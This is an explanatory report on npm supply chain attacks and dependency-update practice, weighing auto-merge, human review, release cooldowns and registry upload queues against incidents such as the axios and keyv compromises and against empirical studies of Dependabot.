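Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* reports that someone took over a maintainer's GitHub account and, on 4 August 2026, put malware into keyv, an npm package for storing data, and eight related packages. The malware, called Mini Shai-Hulud, shares its name with an attack from autumn 2025 that spread itself from one npm package to others.

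Later that month, the same malware appeared in ten versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications. All ten had valid *provenance*, a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign, GHAPPIER, to an npm package that also had valid provenance from trusted publishing.

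A merge rule that required trusted publishing would have held back axios 1.14.1, because the attacker published it from a personal account, but it would have accepted these later releases. Provenance can prove that a package came from the project's usual build system, but it doesn't help if an attacker can make that system build malicious code.

Auto-merge is a plausible route in all three incidents, but it is not documented in any of them. Teams often update development tools like the code generator automatically, and a storage package such as keyv could enter through a lockfile refresh. The number of projects that took the malicious versions this way is unknown.

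The table lists the incidents by date. "Plausible" means that common auto-merge rules could have accepted the release, but no merge is documented.

| Incident | What a merge rule would have seen | Auto-merge as a route |
|---|---|---|
| colors and faker, January 2022 | A patch release of colors and a major release of faker | Plausible for colors, unlikely for faker |
| tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025 | A new digest | Plausible, but labels needed no merge |
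| eslint-config-prettier, July 2025 | Patch releases of a development tool | Plausible |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | Patch releases, mostly of indirect dependencies | Plausible |
| trivy-action, 19 March 2026 | A new digest with the same version number | Bot updates and CI runs documented, but automatic merges not counted |
| Trivy 0.69.4 in Homebrew, 19 March 2026 | A patch release | Documented, but Homebrew's copy was clean |
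| axios, 31 March 2026 | A patch release with one new indirect dependency | Documented, with 50 merges by bots in public repositories |
| keyv and related packages, August 2026 | New package releases | Plausible |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August 2026 | New releases with valid provenance | Plausible |
| GHAPPIER, September 2026 | A package with valid provenance | Plausible |

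## What does human review of these updates catch, and what does it cost?

When a team doesn't auto-merge an update, a developer usually looks at the version numbers, some release notes and the test results, then merges it. This review stops some updates that would break the project, but there is very little evidence that it stops malicious releases. It also takes time. *Dependabot and security pull requests* (Rebatchi, Bissyandé and Moha, 2024) found that security fixes waited a mean of about 20 days when people merged them and about 6 days when the bot did.

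### What a reviewer can see

Suppose Dependabot proposes updating `parse-dates` from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2. The web shop's developer sees the two version numbers, a new hash in the lockfile and usually some release notes, but not the code that changed inside the package. If the update fixes a known vulnerability, the pull request page also has a yellow panel with the severity and a link to an alert. Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues point out in *Securing Dependencies* (2025) that outsiders can't see this panel and that the pull request itself doesn't describe the flaw.

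The main visible sign of trouble in axios 1.14.1 was the new lockfile entry for `plain-crypto-js`. A developer who wondered why a patch release needed another package could have looked it up on npm and found that its latest version was less than an hour old. But ordinary updates also add indirect dependencies, so the entry would have been easy to overlook.

A more diligent reviewer can compare the two versions in the package's public repository. But the files a registry distributes don't have to match that repository, because the publisher uploads them separately. *Depdive*, a tool described in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022), checks packages from npm and the main Python, Ruby and Rust registries for "phantom" files and changes, which are in the release but can't be traced to the source repository. It then calculates how much of the remaining change went through code review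 by the package's own developers.

Depdive found at least one phantom file, which is a file in the published package but not in the repository, in 20.1% of the updates it analysed. Many of these files are probably harmless, since publishers often add compiled or generated files when they package a release. But a reviewer who reads only the repository won't see them, and an attacker who has stolen a publisher's npm account can upload a release that isn't in the repository.

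A reviewer also cannot assume that somebody else has already read the code. In 52.5% of the updates, the package's developers had reviewed only part of the changes. Only 9.0% of the packages had every update in the data fully reviewed, although the sample included some of the most used packages.

Some developers now use an AI model to do this reading. The software consultancy thoughtbot, in *Reviewing Dependabot PRs is boring let Claude do it for you*, describes instructions that have Anthropic's Claude briefly summarize an update, list its risks and recommend whether to merge it. Claude can also use them to work through every open Dependabot pull request in a repository. Thoughtbot says Claude does roughly what a careful person would do, without getting bored. The benefit depends on what the model reads. Release notes leave out many breaking changes, and an attacker won't mention malicious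 code in them, so a summary based on the notes would have the same gaps.

### How closely people look

None of the studies in this section timed developers reading a bot's pull request, so the evidence on attention is indirect. In the survey by He and colleagues, 74% of respondents agreed that Dependabot's pull requests don't take much work to review and merge. Security updates didn't seem to get a closer look, since 56% disagreed that they took more work than other updates.

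The timing data also suggest that many people's first visible action on an ordinary update was to merge it, or that the merge followed soon after. For these updates, the median time until a person did anything visible on the pull request was 0.17 days, and the median time until it merged was 0.18 days. The two medians cover different sets of pull requests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how long people spent reading.

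Developers seem to respond to a clear warning. They merged 30% of the pull requests with a compatibility score below 80%, compared with 80% of those with a perfect score. They merged 70% when the score was unknown, as it nearly always was. The score may not fully explain the difference, because an update that fails in other projects is also more likely to fail the project's own tests.

The axios attack is a rare case where people and bots handled the same malicious release. Bots merged 50 of the pull requests for it, and non-bot accounts merged 45 of the remaining 104, or 43%. If people controlled those accounts, requiring a person to click merge gave projects only modest protection.

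GitGuardian's counts don't show whether anyone read the 45 pull requests before merging them. The other 59 are also weak evidence that review works, because many developers may not have reached the pull request before npm removed the release. GitGuardian describes bot pull requests as "often waved through without scrutiny". This is a security vendor's opinion rather than a measurement, though the 45 merges are consistent with it.

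### Malicious commits under Dependabot's name

Attackers have also impersonated Dependabot. Between 8 and 11 July 2023, they added malicious commits to hundreds of GitHub repositories, most of them belonging to Indonesian accounts. According to *Surprise*, a report by the security vendor Checkmarx, the commits had the message "fix" and appeared to come from `dependabot[bot]`. The attackers could do this because Git lets people enter any author name on a commit.

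The commits added a workflow that sent the project's stored secrets to the attackers' server each time someone pushed code. They also added a line of disguised code to every JavaScript file. That line loaded a script to capture passwords that visitors typed into the project's web pages.

Checkmarx contacted the victims, and one shared access logs. The attackers had used stolen personal access tokens, which let a program act as a developer on GitHub without a second login step. Checkmarx couldn't establish how the attackers got the tokens, but suspects a malicious package took them from the developers' computers.

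The stolen tokens let the attackers push changes directly to a repository, so they didn't need a reviewer's approval. *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, is inconsistent on this point. It says that maintainers merged the commits, but also that the attackers used stolen tokens to push them directly. Checkmarx's account is more detailed and doesn't mention any merges.

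The case is therefore weak evidence about how people review pull requests, but better evidence about what they ignore in a project's history. The attackers evidently expected that people wouldn't look at commits under a familiar name, and Checkmarx noticed them only on 24 July, about two weeks later. Anyone who opened one should have been suspicious, because Dependabot changes version references, which doesn't require editing every JavaScript file. Checkmarx says that many developers don't check Dependabot's changes, but gives no data.

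A commit with a fake author name might get past a human reviewer more easily than a merge rule. The rule in JHipster's repository checks which account opened the pull request, regardless of the name on the commit.

### What people turn down or repair

Developers rarely reject a security update outright. Rebatchi and colleagues collected 401,236 security pull requests by Dependabot, of which 25% were merged, 44% were closed unmerged and 31% were still open. Dependabot itself closed 92% of the unmerged ones that were closed, usually because it had proposed a newer version. People rejected the other 8%, or about 14,000. They merged about 71,000 by hand, roughly five for each one they rejected.

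Reviewers rejected updates mainly because of breaking changes, failed tests and effects on core components. Auto-merge that required passing tests and excluded major releases would have held back the updates that failed tests and some of the others.

Mohayeji and colleagues looked more closely at why people don't merge security updates. Most developers gave no reason, but the researchers found 213 responses with an explanation:

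| Reason | Share of explained responses |
|---|---|
| How the project is run, such as a repository that only mirrors another | 32% |
| Compatibility, mostly breaking changes | 28% |
| How the project uses the package, mostly that it doesn't | 18% |
| Limitations of the bot, such as a proposal on the wrong branch | 10% |
| Dissatisfaction with the bot | 9% |
| Other | 2% |

Suspected malicious code isn't among these groups, so the study provides no examples of review catching an attack. This doesn't show that reviewers would have missed one, because the pull requests date from June 2019 to May 2020 and very few, if any, are likely to have contained malware.

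The unused packages are a better argument for involving a person. A developer who notices that the shop no longer uses `parse-dates` can remove it, which ends both its updates and its risk. Tests won't show that the package is unused, and an auto-merge rule would keep updating it for years.

People also repair code that an update would otherwise break. Luo and colleagues found 4,660 merged pull requests in which a bot proposed an update and people substantially changed the source code or tests. One example is js-wacz, a tool for web archives, where Dependabot proposed moving the file-search package glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The count doesn't show what share of bot updates need such repairs, and some of the human changes may have been unrelated to the update. An auto-merge rule leaves an update open when a required check fails, so people can still make these repairs without having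 to approve every update that passes.

Mohayeji and colleagues searched projects' histories for reversals of about 2,400 merged security updates and found none. This may be partly because over half of the vulnerabilities the bot fixed needed only a patch release. But the search would have missed any project that fixed a problem by editing its own code or moving to a newer version, and a project with weak tests may not have noticed a problem at all.

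### How long updates wait

Most merged updates go in within a few days, but a minority wait for months:

| Study | Pull requests by Dependabot | Share merged | Time until merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfadel and colleagues | 13,003 security updates, 2017–2020 | 65% | Median of one day |
| Mohayeji and colleagues | 4,195 security updates, 2019–2020 | 57% | About half within a day, three-quarters within eleven days |
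| Rebatchi and colleagues | 401,236 security updates | 25% | Median of one day, mean of 16 days |
| Estevão and colleagues | 40,292 updates of all kinds | 60% | 68% within a day, 2% after more than 30 days |

The first study, *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021), covered 2,904 JavaScript projects. The last, *Gerenciamento Automatizado de Dependências* (Estevão, Lott and colleagues, 2025), started from the 500 most-starred GitHub projects, 232 of which had received Dependabot pull requests.

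Rebatchi and colleagues' share looks much lower partly because it includes pull requests that were still open, but excluding them would raise it only to 36%. Their data also come from a much broader range of repositories, probably including many that nobody maintains. The other three studies selected projects for activity or popularity, so their results describe well-kept projects better than typical ones.

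Rebatchi and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison of automatic and manual merging. Dependabot's own auto-merge feature, which GitHub later dropped, accounted for 30% of the merged security updates. Those updates waited a median of zero days and a mean of 5.67 days, compared with a median of two days and a mean of 20.48 days for the updates that people merged.

People handled many updates promptly and left others for a long time, which is why the mean and median differ. About 53% of the manual merges happened within two days. The paper also gives a mean of 43 days, apparently for the slower 47%. Those merges would account for nearly all of the overall mean, since 47% of 43 days is about 20 days.

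The comparison doesn't prove that auto-merge saved two weeks per update. Teams that turned it on probably had better tests and watched their dependencies more closely, and auto-merge left updates that failed a check to people. Some merges credited to the bot may also have followed a person's comment telling it to merge. Even so, a team that merges by hand has to remember to do it, and the long waits suggest people often forget.

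Auto-merge also partly explains the short median merge time that Alfadel and colleagues found. Mohayeji and colleagues noted in 2023 that the earlier study examined Dependabot Preview, which had auto-merge, while their own data came from GitHub's built-in version, which does not. They suggest that this difference is the main reason their merge rate was about nine percentage points lower.

The 2025 study by Mohayeji and colleagues extends the 2023 one and follows each vulnerability rather than each pull request. Of 4,978 vulnerabilities in 978 active JavaScript projects, merging Dependabot's update fixed 53%, developers fixed 30% in some other way, and 16% remained unfixed. Half of the developers' own fixes took at least a month and a half. The researchers estimate that a vulnerability had an 18% chance of remaining for more than a year after Dependabot flagged it.

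The two groups disagree on whether people deal with the most serious flaws first. Alfadel and colleagues found no strong association between a flaw's severity and the time to merge. Mohayeji and colleagues found that a low-severity flaw was 2.3 times as likely as a critical one to remain after a year. The second result seems more relevant to the drawbacks of human review, because no built-in auto-merge feature was hiding differences between severity levels and because Mohayeji and colleagues also counted flaws that nobody had fixed.

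When Rebatchi and colleagues asked repository owners why they left security updates open, most said the updates were a low priority. Others lacked time to review them or considered the flaws minor. Auto-merge could help owners who lack time, but those who consider updates unimportant may never set it up.

### How far behind projects fall

Another way to measure delay is *technical lag*, the age gap between the versions a project uses and the latest ones. He and colleagues calculated it from a project's direct dependencies:

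```
technical lag = average over all direct dependencies of
                max(0, release date of latest version
                       − release date of version in use)
```

If the web shop uses one package that is 60 days behind, another that is 30 days behind and a third that is current, its technical lag is 30 days.

In a study of 613 npm projects that adopted Dependabot, He and colleagues measured the lag in dependency updates. The mean lag fell from 49 days at adoption to 25 days three months later, and the median fell from 14 days to less than 4. The share of projects with no lag rose from 26% to 36% over the same period.

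The bot probably didn't cause the whole improvement, because the mean had already fallen from 74 days to 49 in the three months before adoption. Some teams may have added Dependabot as part of a wider cleanup of their dependencies. To allow for such trends, the researchers fitted a regression that tests for a sudden change at adoption, and estimated a drop of 31 days. But a team that updated many packages by hand in the week it adopted Dependabot would also produce a sudden drop.

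People merged most of Dependabot's pull requests, so the result is about using a bot rather than auto-merge. Projects can therefore stay fairly current with a person approving most updates, at least for the first three months. The sample excluded projects that stopped using the bot within that time.

Low technical lag isn't always good for security. To keep its lag at zero, a project has to install every release as soon as it comes out, and during the axios attack that included the malicious version.

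### Notification fatigue

Requiring a person to approve updates works only as long as people keep responding to them. Mirhosseini and Parnin compared projects that used the update bot Greenkeeper, projects that displayed a badge showing whether their dependencies were current, and projects that used neither. Projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with neither, and projects with the badge upgraded 1.4 times as often, even though the badge doesn't open pull requests. However, teams that display a badge may already care more about updates.

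The surveyed developers worried most about breaking changes, understanding what an update would do, and the work of adapting their code. They worried least about finding out that a new version existed, which was the part of the job the bot did best. Bursts of releases made the noise from pull requests worse. The publisher of request, a package for fetching web pages, once released several versions within minutes to correct small mistakes. Such a burst could trigger three to five pull requests in every project that used both the package and the bot.

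*Studying the Overhead and Crowd-Sourced Risk Assessment Strategy of Dependency Management Bots* (Rombaut, 2022) covers 93,196 issue reports that the bot Greenkeeper opened when a new release seemed to break a project. These reports made up about half of the projects' issues, and the bot also wrote the vast majority of the comments on them. About a fifth of the comments by people indicated a false alarm.

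When an update failed its tests, Greenkeeper often went back to the previous version of the package and ran the tests again. More than two-thirds of these attempts failed. If the tests fail even with the old version, the new release probably didn't cause the failure, and Rombaut traced many of these failures to other causes, such as a badly configured test system. Auto-merge acts only on updates that pass, so a team with unreliable tests would still have to investigate the failures by hand.

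In He and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. But many projects reduced its activity after trying it, and 336 of the 1,823 projects made it check for updates less often. Notification fatigue was the most common reason projects gave for dropping Dependabot, ahead of the lack of an auto-merge feature. Seven projects wanted related updates grouped together, and three complained about the cost of running CI on so many pull requests.

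The volume of updates also makes close reading unrealistic. The median project in that study had 204 pull requests, which would take about three and a half hours to review at one minute each. If reading a package's changes properly took 20 minutes, which is only a guess, the total would be 68 hours.

Fatigue can make a project less safe. In 11 of the cases that Mohayeji and colleagues examined, developers deleted their lockfiles to stop future security alerts. This left their installs unpinned, so new releases could arrive with no pull request to review.

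### Old flaws and bad releases

Requiring a person to merge updates raises a team's risk from known flaws but lowers its risk from bad releases, compared with merging at once. Researchers have measured the risk from known flaws much better. They have dates for hundreds of thousands of security updates, and they have found in several studies that many flaws remain for months after a fix is available. The best count of bad releases merged too soon comes from a vendor and covers only one attack, in public repositories.

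But the studies of delay measure exposure, and none counts how many projects attackers broke into while an update was waiting. Some of the flaws may have been impossible to exploit, for example because the project used the package only for development. Others can cause severe damage. Alfadel and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, where attackers used a flaw in the Apache Struts package to reach the personal data of 143 million people. A fix for that flaw had been available for about two months.

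Rebatchi and colleagues also found that vulnerabilities had been in projects for an average of 512 days before they became publicly known. Saving two weeks after that shortens the total exposure only slightly, but those weeks are dangerous because anyone can read about the flaw and look for projects that still have it.

The two risks also mostly come from different updates. Only 6.9% of the Dependabot pull requests in He and colleagues' data fixed a known vulnerability. Delaying the rest left no known vulnerability unfixed, though it could make a later security fix harder because more changes would have to be adopted at once.

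Security updates are less exposed to a malicious new release than ordinary updates, which go to the latest version. Dependabot proposes a security update only when there is a published advisory, so an attacker can't trigger one just by publishing a new version.

Requiring human review is therefore most harmful for security fixes and most protective for ordinary updates. Much of that protection probably comes from the delay rather than from someone reading the change, and a bot can delay updates by a few days automatically.

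## Does waiting a few days before merging work?

Waiting a few days works well against the most common kind of attack on a popular package, in which a malicious version is published and then removed within hours. If update bots had waited three days in March 2026, npm would have removed the malicious axios release long before any of them proposed it. Waiting does little against malicious code that goes unnoticed for weeks. A three-day wait, Dependabot's default, also looks less effective than the seven-day wait used in the review of past attacks that GitHub cites.

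### From withdrawn packages to malware

A *cooldown* is a minimum age that a release must reach before a tool proposes or installs it. Renovate added one in 2019 under the name `stabilityDays`. According to Tanaka and colleagues, the original concern was stability. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, and a withdrawal could break the build of a project that had already adopted the package. The setting is now called `minimumReleaseAge`, and Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* describes the setting's purpose as protection against supply-chain attacks.

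Dependabot gained an optional cooldown in July 2025. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) lists benefits that mostly concern noise and scheduling, and protection from malicious releases isn't among them. Security soon became the main argument for cooldowns. In 2025 and 2026, several package managers (the programs that install packages) added their own, including npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun for JavaScript and uv for Python. According to eranation, who maintains a tool that sets up cooldowns, pnpm now waits one day by default.

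On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's version updates. Teams can change the period or opt out. Security updates still open immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*.

During the wait, Dependabot opens no pull request, and Renovate by default doesn't create a branch, so CI doesn't run the new code. A human reviewer can't offer that protection. After the wait, auto-merge can still merge the update without anyone reading it.

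A cooldown is less useful against honest mistakes, because publishers often leave faulty versions up, while registries remove malicious ones. Suppose `parse-dates` 2.3.2 comes out on Monday with a bug, and 2.3.3 fixes it on Tuesday. Renovate counts the age of each version separately, so with a three-day cooldown it proposes 2.3.2 on Thursday, and an auto-merge rule may merge the bug although a fix exists.

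### The axios release with a three-day delay

The timeline below compares what happened at JHipster, the project that merged axios 1.14.1 automatically, with what a three-day cooldown would have done.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | With a three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 | The same |
| About 01:00 | Dependabot proposes the update | Dependabot does nothing |
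| About 01:16 | GitHub merges it automatically | There is nothing to merge |
| 03:15 to 03:40, depending on the source | npm removes the release, which JHipster has already merged | npm removes the release |
| 3 April, 00:21 | | The release would become eligible, but it no longer exists |

The margin is more than 68 hours, so a much shorter wait would also have worked. Vishal Agarwal, quoted by the security vendor ReversingLabs, thinks a 12-hour cooldown would have prevented most of the damage. Datadog Security Labs recommends waiting a week, or at least a day.

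A cooldown does not prevent most of the damage if only the bots wait. Most of the repositories that GitGuardian examined took the malicious release without a bot's pull request, and the first known infection came before any known bot had reacted. A cooldown in Dependabot does not affect a developer who runs `npm install`, so the package manager on each machine needs its own setting. GitGuardian recommends configuring every package manager on a machine, even unused ones, partly because a coding agent might choose one that nobody had configured.

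Renovate's maintainers also recommend setting a cooldown in both the bot and the package manager. The bot leaves transitive dependencies to the package manager, so a routine update could otherwise bring in an indirect package published minutes earlier. Renovate passes npm a cutoff date to prevent this. But if the lockfile already contains a package newer than that date, npm reports an error and Renovate tries again without the cutoff.

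The axios attacker published an earlier version of `plain-crypto-js` about 18 hours before the attack, according to the maintainer's timeline that Solar Designer quotes. The attacker may have wanted to give the package some history, but this wouldn't have got the malicious version past a cooldown, which checks the age of each version rather than the age of the package.

### Counting the attacks a delay would have stopped

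William Woodruff made the best-known case for waiting in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). In eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, less than a week passed between the malicious release and its discovery or removal. Woodruff concluded that cooldowns are free and easy, and could reduce exposure by 80–90%.

Ten hand-picked attacks can't support a percentage that precise. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Lobsters, where Woodruff posts as yossarian, one commenter objected that the attacks all came from a time when few projects waited, so attackers had no reason to plan for a delay. Woodruff agreed that the figure describes the past and isn't a forecast, but added that even half of it would be extremely good for a measure that takes so little effort.

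GitHub justifies its three-day default by citing a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. The review is almost certainly *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a blog post with the same number of incidents, dates and examples. The post tested a delay of seven days, not three. It finds that this delay would have blocked 11 of the incidents, narrowed the exposure in 2 and not helped in 8, and these totals match its table.

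The table below sorts the 11 successes again, this time for a three-day delay in an update bot. The durations come from the review.

| Incident | How long the malicious code was available | Effect of a three-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| axios, ua-parser-js, Solana web3.js | 4 to 5 hours | Blocks it |
| Nx | About a day | Blocks it |
| Ultralytics YOLO | 1 to 2 days | Blocks it |
| Gluestack | "Days" | Unclear |
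| PyTorch's torchtriton | About 5 days | Too short |
| Ledger Connect Kit | About 5 hours | None for apps that didn't pin a version |
| Trivy, tj-actions and reviewdog (GitHub Actions) | 2 hours to 3 days | Uncertain |

The three GitHub Actions cases are uncertain because an attacker can move an existing version label to new code, as happened with Trivy and tj-actions. Renovate's documentation warns that after such a move, the bot may count from the original release date, so the malicious code can pass the age check immediately. In the Ledger case, the CHAINS research project at KTH, a Swedish university, attributes the spread to apps that hadn't pinned an exact version. Those apps updated without a bot's pull request.

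That leaves five clear successes, or nine if the delay would have worked in every unclear or uncertain case. The review includes five incidents that a package delay could never have affected, such as the SolarWinds breach, and states that these lower the success rate. Of the other 16 incidents, a three-day delay would have blocked between five and nine. GitHub's claim applies only to a majority of the "short-lived publishes", not to a majority of all 21 incidents.

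Both lists also leave out attacks that nobody has discovered, which are the ones a delay is least likely to stop. Some malware lasts for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a Python package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI, the main Python registry, from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. These were separate packages that a developer had to choose, and a bot wouldn't normally have introduced them as updates, so they are better evidence about how much scanners miss than about auto-merge.

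### Who waits

Before the default changed, few projects waited. Of the 1,462 popular repositories in Tanaka and colleagues' study, 135 (9.2%) set a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Adoption grew most in March and April 2026, and the axios attack on 31 March may explain some of the later adoptions.

The adopters were busier projects. They had a median of 54 Dependabot pull requests over the period, compared with 19 for the others, and about twice as many contributors. They were also more likely to publish a security policy.

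The 135 repositories had 244 general cooldowns, since a repository can set a different one for each package ecosystem it uses. Most of these (157, or 64.3%) were seven days, and the full range was two to 42 days. Fewer than a tenth of the configurations set separate cooldowns for major, minor or patch releases. Projects that later changed their general cooldown always lengthened it, from three or four days to seven.

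Many adopters added a waiting period after a tool warned them. The researchers could identify a motive for 92 of the 135 decisions. Security played a part in 83 and was the only motive in 75. Of those 75, 43 followed a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for likely mistakes. The linter was usually zizmor, which Woodruff wrote. Its default threshold is seven days, which may explain why that number is so common. Tanaka and colleagues warn that the popularity of seven days doesn't show that it is the best choice.

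No repository gave up its cooldown entirely. Three Homebrew repositories removed theirs while the maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, then restored them. A few projects exempted particular packages, such as their own packages or cryptographic libraries that they wanted to patch quickly.

These figures predate the three-day default, which now applies to every Dependabot user who hasn't changed it. How many have opted out is unknown.

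### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

The main objection to cooldowns is that they depend on other people not having one. Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* is the fullest version. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cooldown protects a project only if somebody discovers the malware before the wait ends.
2. The people who discover it are those who installed the release immediately, often because it harmed them.
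3. If everyone waits, nobody installs the release during that time, so nobody discovers it.

If everyone waited three days, each attack would presumably just happen three days later. If only some people wait, they are safe at the expense of the rest, whom Paterson calls "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". Paterson thinks it is wrong to rely on others this way, even when it protects those who wait.

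Woodruff argues that malicious releases can be discovered without victims. In a Lobsters thread about the article, Woodruff agrees that people who use cooldowns are free-riding, but says they are free-riding on security companies, which compete to find malware first because it brings them customers. Those companies can scan a release as soon as it is public, whether or not anyone has installed it. Woodruff says that scanners found the malicious releases of Trivy and LiteLLM, a Python package for calling AI models, and that their timely discovery didn't depend on anyone being harmed.

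Paterson accepts much of this. The article notes how good automated scanners are becoming, and in the thread Paterson argues that the victims suffer almost needlessly, because scanners only need more time. The remaining dispute is mostly about fairness. Paterson's example is a company that waits two weeks to adopt LiteLLM while people at home, who have never heard of cooldowns, install it on the first day.

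Known discoveries of malicious packages partly support each side. In Woodruff's favour, GitHub runs its own detection of malicious npm packages and found that more than half of the new npm reports in a shared industry database came from its own advisories. Scanning therefore catches a lot of malware without victims having to report it. But Woodruff concedes that much of this malware is crude and that scanners may become less accurate as attackers improve.

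The Trivy case is less clear than Woodruff suggests. StepSecurity's tool detected the malicious code, but only after k8gb's CI had run it, and Huntress likewise relies on monitoring its customers' computers. If everyone waited, tools like these would detect nothing during the wait unless the security companies also ran new releases on their own machines.

The axios maintainer's timeline places the first outside detections and the first user reports at about the same time, roughly 40 minutes after the release, but doesn't show who was first. GitGuardian helped investigate a LiteLLM infection that was discovered because a computer was unusually busy, after existing monitoring had missed it. This case shows that victims sometimes notice what tools miss, though it doesn't contradict Woodruff's account of who first found the malicious release.

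XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, is the best example for Paterson's argument. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in it after investigating a half-second delay when logging in, according to *patch fast let it bake*. The engineer was using a test version of the Debian operating system, which already included the backdoored release. Scanners might also have missed the subtle malicious code in the npm package event-stream. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) concludes that conventional program analysis would probably not have caught it.

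If everyone waited before merging, scanners would probably still find quick, noisy attacks, but discoveries that depend on early users would come later. A three-day delay matters little for a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, which was public for about five weeks before anyone found it.

### Holding releases at the registry

Paterson's alternative is an *upload queue*. A publisher would send a release to npm or PyPI as now, but the registry would wait some days before letting the public install it. Meanwhile, scanners could examine the release, the registry could show what had changed, and volunteers could choose to try it early. Debian already works this way, and its packages normally wait two to ten days before reaching the "testing" version.

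A queue would have done more than a bot's cooldown during the axios attack because it would also have covered unpinned installs, including the one Huntress saw 89 seconds after the release. Paterson suggests the registry notify all of a project's maintainers when a release enters the queue. The attacker controlled the lead maintainer's accounts, but another axios maintainer responded within 80 minutes of the release even without such a notice.

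Woodruff agrees that a queue is the more correct design but thinks it is much harder to achieve. Someone at the registry would have to decide which urgent fixes may skip the wait, and registries such as PyPI aren't organized for that. Paterson replies that Debian has managed it for decades on a small budget, and that registries could charge companies for faster review. But Debian has a limited set of trusted uploaders, while anyone can publish on PyPI. The community-run Ruby registry gem.coop already offers a 48-hour delay as a test feature, so a queue seems technically manageable.

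In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad proposes releasing each version in stages. Like Paterson, quad is concerned that cooldowns rely on someone else installing first. Staged releases would still expose an early group, but the registry could choose that group at random instead of leaving the risk to whoever hadn't heard of cooldowns.

### What a delay can't stop

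The XZ Utils attacker spent two to three years earning the project's trust before adding the backdoor. The 21-incident review lists the exposure as "2+ years", but that is the length of this preparation. The malicious releases were public for five weeks, which is still far longer than any common cooldown. Ordinary users were mostly safe because stable versions of operating systems adopt new packages slowly, often after many months. A web shop that waited that long for every update would fall badly behind.

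Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that even a 30-day-old release isn't automatically safe. Sonatype has reason to stress this because it sells a product that inspects releases and blocks suspicious ones. Its criticism is still fair, and it accepts short cooldowns as an extra layer of protection.

A delay does not stop sabotage by a maintainer if people take longer than the delay to notice it. In March 2022, the maintainer of the npm package node-ipc added code that wiped files on computers in Russia, and the review estimates that this code remained available for weeks. The sabotage of the colors package was much more obvious. The review's text says no delay would have caught the colors sabotage, but its table lists a delay as narrowing the exposure. The table is more convincing, because a project that waited a few days would probably have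 heard about the problem before merging the update.

### The exemption for security updates

Dependabot and Renovate both skip the cooldown for security updates, so an attacker might try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix. The bots act on published advisories, so an alarming changelog isn't enough. Woodruff notes that a maintainer normally has to approve an advisory, which is an obstacle unless the attacker has taken over the maintainer's account, as the axios attacker had.

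GitHub's staff also verify the affected package, its version range and the severity before they publish a reviewed advisory about a vulnerability. This would make it hard for an attacker to use a wholly invented flaw, but the staff don't necessarily read the code of the version that supposedly fixes the flaw. An attacker could also spread news of a false emergency to persuade people to override their own cooldowns. No documented attack seems to have used either method.

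The exemption also does not cover fixes that nobody has announced. Sometimes a publisher fixes a flaw in an ordinary release and the advisory comes later, or never. Dependabot treats such a release as a version update and holds it for three days, while anyone who compares the two versions can work out what the flaw was.

Those three days are a small part of the usual delay. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined how Java projects adopted releases that fix security flaws, and found that the median time from release to adoption was 110.6 days even among projects with signs of using Dependabot. But for a team that otherwise auto-merges updates within hours, a cooldown accounts for nearly all of the delay.

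In 824 cases (84.3%), the flaw was already public before the project opened a pull request or issue about the fix. The exemption would have applied to most of these updates by the time anyone acted, but this is partly because the projects were so slow to act.

Removing the exemption for security fixes would be worse. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* argues that a flat cooldown in a package manager blocks the tools that install those fixes. Dependabot avoids this in its security pull requests by turning off the cooldown in pnpm and newer versions of Yarn. A developer who installs a fix by hand has to know how to turn it off.

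### Have attackers adapted?

There doesn't yet seem to be a documented case of attackers timing malicious code to outlast a cooldown. The GHAPPIER campaign that Mascellino describes got around provenance checks, which are a different defence. The long-running npm campaign that Arghire describes began in 2023, two years before Dependabot had a cooldown, so it isn't a reaction to one.

Some malware already pauses before acting. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading npm malware, under *Delay Execution*. Shai-Hulud delayed its larger payloads by moving them to a background process, and other examples listed there describe pauses of seconds or minutes. Such delays may help malware avoid notice on one machine, but they are too short to outlast a three-day wait before merging.

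However, attackers might hide code that does nothing until a typical cooldown has passed, as one commenter in the Lobsters discussion outlined. Scanners could try to trigger the code by running the package with a false clock, but the attacker could then check the time over the internet. Generative AI may also make the code easier to hide. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports Amazon's view that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like.

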